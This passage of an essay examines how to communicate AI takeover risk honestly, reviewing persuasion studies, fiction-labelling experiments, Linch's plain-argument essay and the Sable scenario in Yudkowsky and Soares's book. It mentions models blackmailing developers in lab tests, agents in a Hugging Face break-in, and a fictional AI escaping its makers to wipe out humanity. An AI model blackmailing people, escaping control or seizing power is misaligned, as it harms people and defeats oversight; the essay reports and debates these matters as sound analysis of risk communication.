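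One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates but among those people found most compelling, and overall its results were much like those of the real arguments. Either people weren't absorbing the arguments or their answers were mostly noise. The argument that experts are worried did worst, which fits what happened when Engagious's first script relied on famous executives. In an earlier, smaller round that also listed counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. The whole exercise, which AI Impacts describes as "small and scrappy", included no stories for comparison.

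Longer warnings can change people's views without telling a story. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to takeover. The articles weren't entirely plain, since one excerpt compared AI to nuclear weapons and said the clock was ticking.

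In the main part of the experiment, another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions used human terms, such as how the models "think", and others avoided them. The choice of terms made little or no difference to what people believed. Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than wording. Using a few human verbs is very different from telling a story about a character like Turry, but the result gives communicators little reason to think they need human terms to influence readers.

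Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest to comparing an argument with a story directly. Participants in its survey of 111 AI experts each read one randomly chosen text. One was a summary of the case for worry by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and another was a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The others were an older essay on dangerous technologies and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

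Readers' beliefs barely changed, and Field found no significant differences between the texts, though readers found Russell's the most convincing. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text if they were split evenly, so Field could easily have missed a real difference. Experts may also be harder to persuade than the public because they already have opinions. One complained that the reading offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

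A survey at Harvard gives a better idea of what a longer explanation can do. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes discussing the arguments with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and then took audience questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of audience surveys from before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys with responses that could be matched.

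They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. That sounds like a jump of 20 points, but it comes partly from offering people only seven ranges to choose from. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

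| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped they would and who co-wrote the study. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and its estimates were high before anyone spoke. AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question, though that question did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

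The survey can't separate the effect of argument from the effect of story, because everyone heard the same talk and discussion. If Soares used a memorable example, nobody in the room heard the argument without it. So neither defenders of plain explanation nor defenders of stories can claim the result as support. To separate the two effects, Kestin and Soares would have needed a second audience that heard the same claims told differently, and questions testing whether people could explain how a takeover might happen.

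It is also unclear whether the newcomers ended up better informed. Before the event, people's estimates didn't depend noticeably on how much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, those who knew less tended to give higher estimates than those who knew more. The newcomers may have learned a strong argument that the experts had already taken into account, or they may have been swayed by a persuasive speaker whose weak points the experts could see. Only ten people called themselves experts, and two of them changed their answers, so the figures fit either explanation.

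## How to tell such a story honestly

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists who speak to the public have two conflicting duties. As scientists, they owe people the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but they are also human beings who want to prevent a disaster, and for that they need the public's attention. So they have to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist has to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest. He then added "I hope that means being both", which people who quote him usually leave out.

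In 1996 the economist Julian Simon wrote in the American Physical Society's newsletter that Schneider had told scientists to consider "stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon admitted the mistake to the editor, but Schneider complained in a reply that the corrected version still left out the last line of the quotation.

That line shows that Schneider wasn't recommending lies, but it doesn't help a scientist who has thirty seconds on television and has to leave something out. In his more practical reply to Simon, he recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. For example, if a pilot announces a one-in-ten chance that the landing gear won't come down, the passengers understand at once that this is serious and that they will probably be fine. Schneider also thought scientists should write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who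 hears the short version can look up the caveats. When they give a probability, he wanted them to say whether it is objective or subjective and what it is based on.

Telling the story at several lengths helps careful readers more than it helps a general audience. *AI 2027* came with five appendices, but journalists still got its dates wrong.

### What the story is for

Schneider was talking about interviews, and stories raise problems of their own. *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science* (Dahlstrom and Ho, 2012) suggests that communicators ask themselves whether they want people to understand or to agree, which parts of the story have to be accurate, and whether they should tell a story at all.

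It matters whether a story is meant to help people understand or to win their agreement. Stories persuade people much less once they notice the attempt, but help them understand just as well when the purpose is obvious. So a communicator can ask whether the story would still work if it opened with a statement of its purpose. If it wouldn't, it depends on the audience not noticing that purpose.

Dahlstrom and Ho think persuasion may be justified for something like vaccination, and they borrow a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to escape and only needs to know how. In a dispute like abortion, people want different things, and no scientific finding can settle it. Persuasion is easier to defend in the tornado case. AI takeover doesn't quite fit either description. Hardly anyone wants it, but informed people disagree about whether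 it is coming, and how much progress to give up to prevent it is partly a question of values. That makes it a poor candidate for persuasion that people aren't supposed to notice.

A made-up story can be more accurate than a true one. Dahlstrom and Ho give the example of explaining what rising seas will do. A true story would have to be about something else, such as how a scientist made the prediction, while an invented one can show a person living with the sea at the predicted height. The same applies to stories about AI takeover, because no takeover has happened.

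A story can also mislead even when every detail is accurate. Someone who refuses a vaccine and then catches polio is a possible case, but far from a typical one. Some inaccuracies, on the other hand, do no harm. If a story about making ethanol has yeast waiting for the right temperature to eat its lunch of sugar, people learn how the process works and don't take the description literally, because they already know roughly what yeast is. Few people know what an AI system is like, so a storyteller who gives one human habits or feelings, such as a grudge, can't rely on the audience to discount them.

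Dahlstrom and Ho worry that scientists who tell stories at all could lose credibility, though when they wrote, nobody had studied what the public expects of scientists. They also point out that other people will tell stories anyway, so a scientist who refuses may just be leaving the storytelling to them.

### Three rules

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that some of the least sensible voices on AI risk became the loudest in 2023 and 2024. They used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and he thinks this made a backlash inevitable. He wants people to discuss the risk soberly and factually and to admit what they don't know. He also thinks they don't need a "specific narrow story" about how AI would escape control, because it's enough to point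 out that systems that are intelligent, act on their own, pursue consistent aims and are hard to control could be extremely dangerous.

His own essay shows how hard it is to avoid sounding like science fiction. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, and its section on losing control of AI is named after a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He warns that an AI might conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players to win, or decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals. He means these as serious possibilities. A strict ban on anything that sounds like science fiction would remove them from the essay, whether or not they are likely.

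Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that any plain statement about very powerful AI will sound like science fiction. He thinks labels such as "doomerism" and "quasi-religious" let readers dismiss sincere warnings without answering the arguments. He blames the backlash mainly on people with money and power at stake, and on a feeling that the warnings must have been overblown because nothing terrible had happened yet. He writes that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying," and he dislikes Amodei's habit of writing "autonomy risks" instead of "AI takeover".

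Neither of them offers much evidence about what caused the backlash. Amodei asks people not to call for extreme measures without evidence, and also not to sound like a film. The second request is about style rather than evidence, so a true warning can fail to meet it.

A second possible rule is to tell the story but mark it as one possibility, as the *AI 2027* team tried to do. A third is to tell whatever story moves people. Hardly anyone defends this in public, and it is more or less what Simon accused Schneider of. It is still tempting, because a person who believes billions of lives are at stake may think a little exaggeration is justified.

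### Whether the audience believes what the speaker believes

A fair way to compare these rules is to ask whether the audience ends up believing roughly what the speaker believes.

Suppose Maria, who works on AI safety, thinks there is a 10% chance of AI takeover. On Monday she tells a gripping story about it, and her listeners put the chance at 60% on average. On Tuesday she gives a different audience a bland talk about "challenges in the governance of advanced systems", and they put it at 0.1%. She may have said nothing false on either day, but she misled both audiences.

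It isn't obvious which talk was worse. Monday's audience is off by 50 percentage points and Tuesday's by only 9.9, but Tuesday's is further off in odds. Maria's 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The Monday audience's 60% is odds of 3 to 2, which is 13.5 times higher than Maria's, and the Tuesday audience's 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, which is 111 times lower.

How people act on the number matters more than either measure. Someone who would support strict rules for AI companies if she thought the risk was above 5% supports them after the gripping story, as Maria would want, but not after the bland talk. The gripping story also persuades a student to drop out of university, because he would leave if he thought the risk was above 50%, and Maria would be horrified. Whether exaggerating errs on the side of caution depends on what the listener has to decide, though people who exaggerate often assume it does.

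The same question applies to more than the probability. Maria has still misled a listener who leaves with her 10% estimate but pictures soldiers fighting robots, when she expects people to hand over control gradually. An average can also hide a failure, because if half the audience says 0% and half says 20%, the average is 10% even though nobody agrees with her.

One objection is that listeners can understand a speaker and still disagree. Someone might understand Maria perfectly, decide that she is wrong and put the chance at 2%, even though she has been honest with him. So it's better to ask the audience both what they think the chance is and what they think Maria thinks it is. If most people answer "about one in ten" to the second question, she has been clear, whatever they answer to the first. A speaker could do this with a show of hands.

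Checking whether the audience ends up with the speaker's beliefs also tests only whether the speaker is honest, not whether those beliefs are true. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer from the week of Coxon's resignation, lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, and Elon Musk around 20%. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If each of them conveyed their view perfectly to a different audience, every audience would have heard an honest speaker, but most would end up badly wrong. An honest speaker also believes that other informed people disagree, and the audience should learn that too. Geoffrey Hinton does this well when he gives a figure of 10% to 20% and adds that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

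By this standard, telling whatever story moves people is a bad policy, because it gives the speaker no reason to stop exaggerating. If people who put the chance at 60% sign more petitions than people who put it at 10%, then under that policy Maria should aim for 60%, and then for 90%. She might reply that people discount what they hear, so she has to suggest 60% to get them to 10%, like a seller who raises the price because buyers will haggle. But this misleads everyone who takes her at her word, and it teaches the others to discount the next speaker, who may not be exaggerating.

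Amodei's rule limits which words people use, but sober words can still leave an audience with the wrong belief. According to Axios, Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. In the essay he writes that if people act decisively and carefully, "our odds are good", and that nothing in it is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". These statements are consistent, since a 75% to 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe is, in a sense, good odds. But a reader who mainly remembered the quoted phrases could easily guess that he puts the risk at 1%.

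Labeling the story as one possibility comes closest to what honesty requires, as long as people notice and remember the label. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Labelling a story as fiction

The simplest device, a label saying that the story is invented, is also the best tested. In the experiments reported in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000), students read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Some copies presented it as a newspaper report and others as a short story from a fiction magazine. One experiment added a version presented as a doctor's dream. The students then answered questions on topics such as how common stabbings are and whether psychiatric patients should go out unsupervised.

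Across three experiments, with 97, 69 and 274 students, the label did not consistently affect how absorbed students were in the story or what they believed afterwards. More absorbed students tended to hold beliefs that matched the story, whichever label they had seen.

About a third of the students in each experiment couldn't correctly say afterwards whether they had read fact or fiction, even though the label was in bold type. That could explain why the label had no effect. Among those who remembered, the few differences were inconsistent. In one experiment, people who thought the story was fiction expected more violence in the real world. In another, people who thought it was true were more willing to restrict psychiatric patients.

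In a fourth experiment, with 258 students, Green and Brock made the label much harder to miss. Before reading, students had to circle whether the story was fact or fiction, and then saw the right answer. This time only 11 of 165 readers got it wrong afterwards. Green and Brock also used a different story, a gentle one about a boy and his dog stranded on an ice floe. It still had the same effect whether it was labelled fact or fiction. They also included people who hadn't read the story, so they could show that it had changed beliefs at all. Readers scored 4.75 on a seven-point scale of agreement with its message about loyalty and friendship, compared with 4.50 for those who hadn't read it.

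Green and Brock did weaken the story's effect when they told some readers to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader. These readers were less absorbed and scored 4.65, compared with 4.86 for those who read normally. This suggests that how people read a story matters more than what is printed at the top of the page, though no storyteller would ask people to read this way.

Later studies mostly support this. Chung, Garst and colleagues (2006), in *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling*, gave 392 students a speech labeled as either a real event or a dramatic creation. Students seemed to read the "real" speech more critically, but it was equally persuasive under either label. If anything, calling something fiction may make people read it less critically. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested 81 people and found that a fictional story's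 influence on their beliefs grew after they had read it. A takeover story might work the same way, with people remembering the plot longer than the disclaimer.

Labeling a story as fake may reduce its influence more than labeling it as fiction. Appel and Maleckar, in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, compared stories presented as fact, fiction or fake, and found that fiction was more persuasive than fake because readers became more absorbed in it. But nobody who sincerely believes in a danger will label their account of it a fake. Storytellers also can't count on a later correction to undo a story's effect. Green and Donahue (2011), in *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception*, found that a supposedly factual story still affected readers' beliefs after they learned it was false.

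None of these experiments used a story about the future. Readers already know that the events of a takeover story haven't happened, so they learn very little from the label "fiction". They need to know how likely the events are, and the label doesn't help with that. For example, a novel about a flood in Bangladesh is fiction, even though floods are common there.

### Numbers, several endings and real events

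A more direct approach is to put probabilities next to the scenes, but the evidence, which comes from other subjects, is discouraging. Dahlstrom and Ho describe research in which vivid examples distorted people's sense of a risk even when they had also read that the risk was low. If that applies to AI, a reader who sees "10%" beside a gripping scene will still come away thinking the risk is higher than 10%, though the number may lower their estimate somewhat. Nobody seems to have tested a takeover story with and without its probabilities.

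The writer also has to say which event the number refers to. If Maria prints "10%" next to a scene in which an AI shuts down the power grid, readers may think 10% is the probability of that scene, when she means the probability of any kind of takeover. She would have to say that the figure covers every route to takeover, and that takeover doesn't necessarily mean extinction.

Telling several stories instead of one should stop people fixating on a single plot. Axios described two broad ways AI could lead to catastrophe, people using it as a weapon and people losing control of it, and didn't follow either through to a final scene. The *AI 2027* team recommends using more than one scenario, though mainly for testing policies. Using several stories to give a general audience more accurate beliefs is still only a recommendation.

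A dramatized story could easily mislead, because people may take the space an outcome gets as a sign of how likely it is. If a writer who thinks AI has a 10% chance of taking over writes one ending with a takeover and one without, some readers will conclude that she thinks the chances are even. To match her view, she would need nine endings without a takeover for each one with it, which would be hard to publish. Ten different stories that all end in takeover would be even more misleading, since they would make it seem unavoidable. It would be easier to write one story and have a character or the author say plainly that other outcomes are more likely.

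Using real incidents solves some of these problems. An audience can look up the Hugging Face break-in, and the storyteller can't invent a motive for the agents without risking correction. In Engagious's focus groups, the nearest thing to a test, the break-in seemed to work better than warnings from famous people. But real events can be as unrepresentative as the polio case. An audience that hears about one break-in doesn't learn how many tests passed without incident. A careful speaker would also say how the break-in differed from a takeover.

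### Starting from what people choose

Another suggestion is to begin with human decisions. In online discussions of what some call the "Mom test", writers who worry about AI ask whether their story would make sense to a mother with no interest in technology. They suggest starting, for example, with companies that rush because they are greedy or afraid of falling behind, and then having generals and managers put AI in charge of things because it works. They also advise using conventional weapons rather than exotic ones, and leaving out engineered viruses and boiling oceans.

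Starting with human decisions makes a story more honest as well as easier to believe. It shows the companies' role in what happened, which answers Ball's complaint that the coverage blames the machine. It also shows the audience where somebody could have acted differently.

One person in the discussion objected to the advice about viruses, saying that biological weapons are a real weakness and that they had found British civil servants willing to take the subject seriously in 2023. The reply was that a mother who has to accept both dangerous AI and dangerous viruses now has two things she doesn't understand. That may be true, but if a speaker thinks an engineered virus is the likeliest way for AI to kill people, and describes drones because they are easier to believe, the audience ends up with a belief the speaker doesn't share. It is fine to choose the easiest of several examples the speaker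 finds equally plausible, but not one the speaker finds implausible.

Linch (2026), a writer who has helped fund AI safety research, makes the related complaint that many existing introductions to the subject "sound like science fiction", which may once have been unavoidable but no longer is, because writers can now point to enough in the real world. Linch wrote an alternative, *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026).

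The essay starts with companies that say they want to build AI that is better than people at nearly everything, and are spending billions on it. They also have strong commercial and military reasons to make it pursue goals on its own, because an AI that runs a factory is worth more than one that gives advice about running it. Developers can't write down such a system's goals the way they can write down what ordinary software should do. They train it and then correct the bad behaviour they notice. So Linch concludes that very capable systems may end up with goals slightly different from ours and act on them. The essay mentions real incidents, such as models blackmailing their developers in laboratory tests. It has no plot, and Linch stresses that the AI doesn't need to be evil, conscious or hateful for this to happen.

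This is close to the plain explanation that critics of dramatized stories ask for, and it is far from bland. But Linch admits to having only partly succeeded, since some unnecessary details stayed in because the essay wasn't interesting without them. That is slight evidence in favor of dramatized stories. Linch calls the essay plausibly the best introduction for at least some people and invites correction, but hasn't tested the claim.

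Linch's essay also doesn't give a probability for the catastrophe. Linch writes that neither doom nor survival is inevitable and wouldn't want to bet our lives on the companies' current methods. A person could write that whether they thought the chance was 5% or 80%. Readers have to guess which is closer to Linch's view, so an explanation without any story can fail to convey what its author believes, just as a thriller can.

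### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good test of this because one of its three parts is an invented story. In it, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and eventually wipes out humanity.

The authors present the story as one possibility by calling that part of the book "One Extinction Scenario". *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject from the institute where they both work, argues that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, but that extinction is still the outcome to expect. Similarly, someone playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict the result. So the authors treat the route as a guess and the ending as very nearly certain if somebody builds a superintelligence.

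They are therefore in a different position from Maria. If a reader finishes the book thinking that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, the story hasn't exaggerated the authors' view. Many informed people think that view is wrong, but that doesn't make the storytelling dishonest. Readers are more likely to misunderstand the story in other ways. They might decide that the danger has passed because companies have blocked the particular steps Sable took. Or they might forget the "if" in the title and conclude that everyone is going to die, when the authors wrote the book to persuade governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Nobody seems to have asked readers what they took from the story, so it's hard to say how common either mistake is.

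In their review, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence. In the chapter with the main argument for why AI would turn out hostile, they counted about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary AI called Mink, but practically no research on real systems. They compare this to theology because it consists of long chains of reasoning about beings that don't exist, explained through unclear allegories. The reviewers have a stake in the argument because they founded Mechanize, an AI start-up, and, as they say at the start of the review, their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

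Their complaint about dragons is a good example. Some people hope that AI will become powerful slowly enough for us to fix problems as they arise. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by imagining people who try to enslave young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, they will eventually become adults and burn their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that since there are no dragons, nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer. They're right that the parable isn't evidence. It explains what Yudkowsky and Soares mean, but the reader still needs a reason to think that AI is like a dragon rather than a car, which engineers made safer one model at a time.

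A reader who commented on the review defended the book by arguing that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are very capable, so people have to rely partly on logic. That is a reasonable defense of arguing without direct evidence, but a weaker defense of arguing through fiction. An author can instead set out the logic in numbered steps, which makes a faulty step much easier to find. The reviewers say they struggled to identify the book's premises.

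Yudkowsky and Soares did give evidence from real systems, but much of it is in an online appendix that people who read only the book won't see. The appendix lists six kinds of incident, including models blackmailing people in tests and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares take these as signs that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are thoroughly human. Both sides accept that the incidents happened but disagree about what they mean, and a general audience can follow and judge that argument. Readers can't have the same kind of argument about Sable, because Yudkowsky and Soares invented its motives.

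Simplifying a story can also mislead people who know the subject well. Yudkowsky's best-known example, which predates Sable by years, is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. In a remark that Zvi quotes, Yudkowsky says he gave it one goal because one is easier to discuss than a hundred, and that an AI with a hundred goals would be just as dangerous. But in his essay, Amodei treats the single goal as a hidden assumption of the whole theory, and argues against the theory partly on the ground that real models don't have just one goal. If the head of an AI company can mistake a simplification for a premise, so can people with no training in AI. Physics teachers handle the same problem with frictionless surfaces by telling students that real surfaces have friction.
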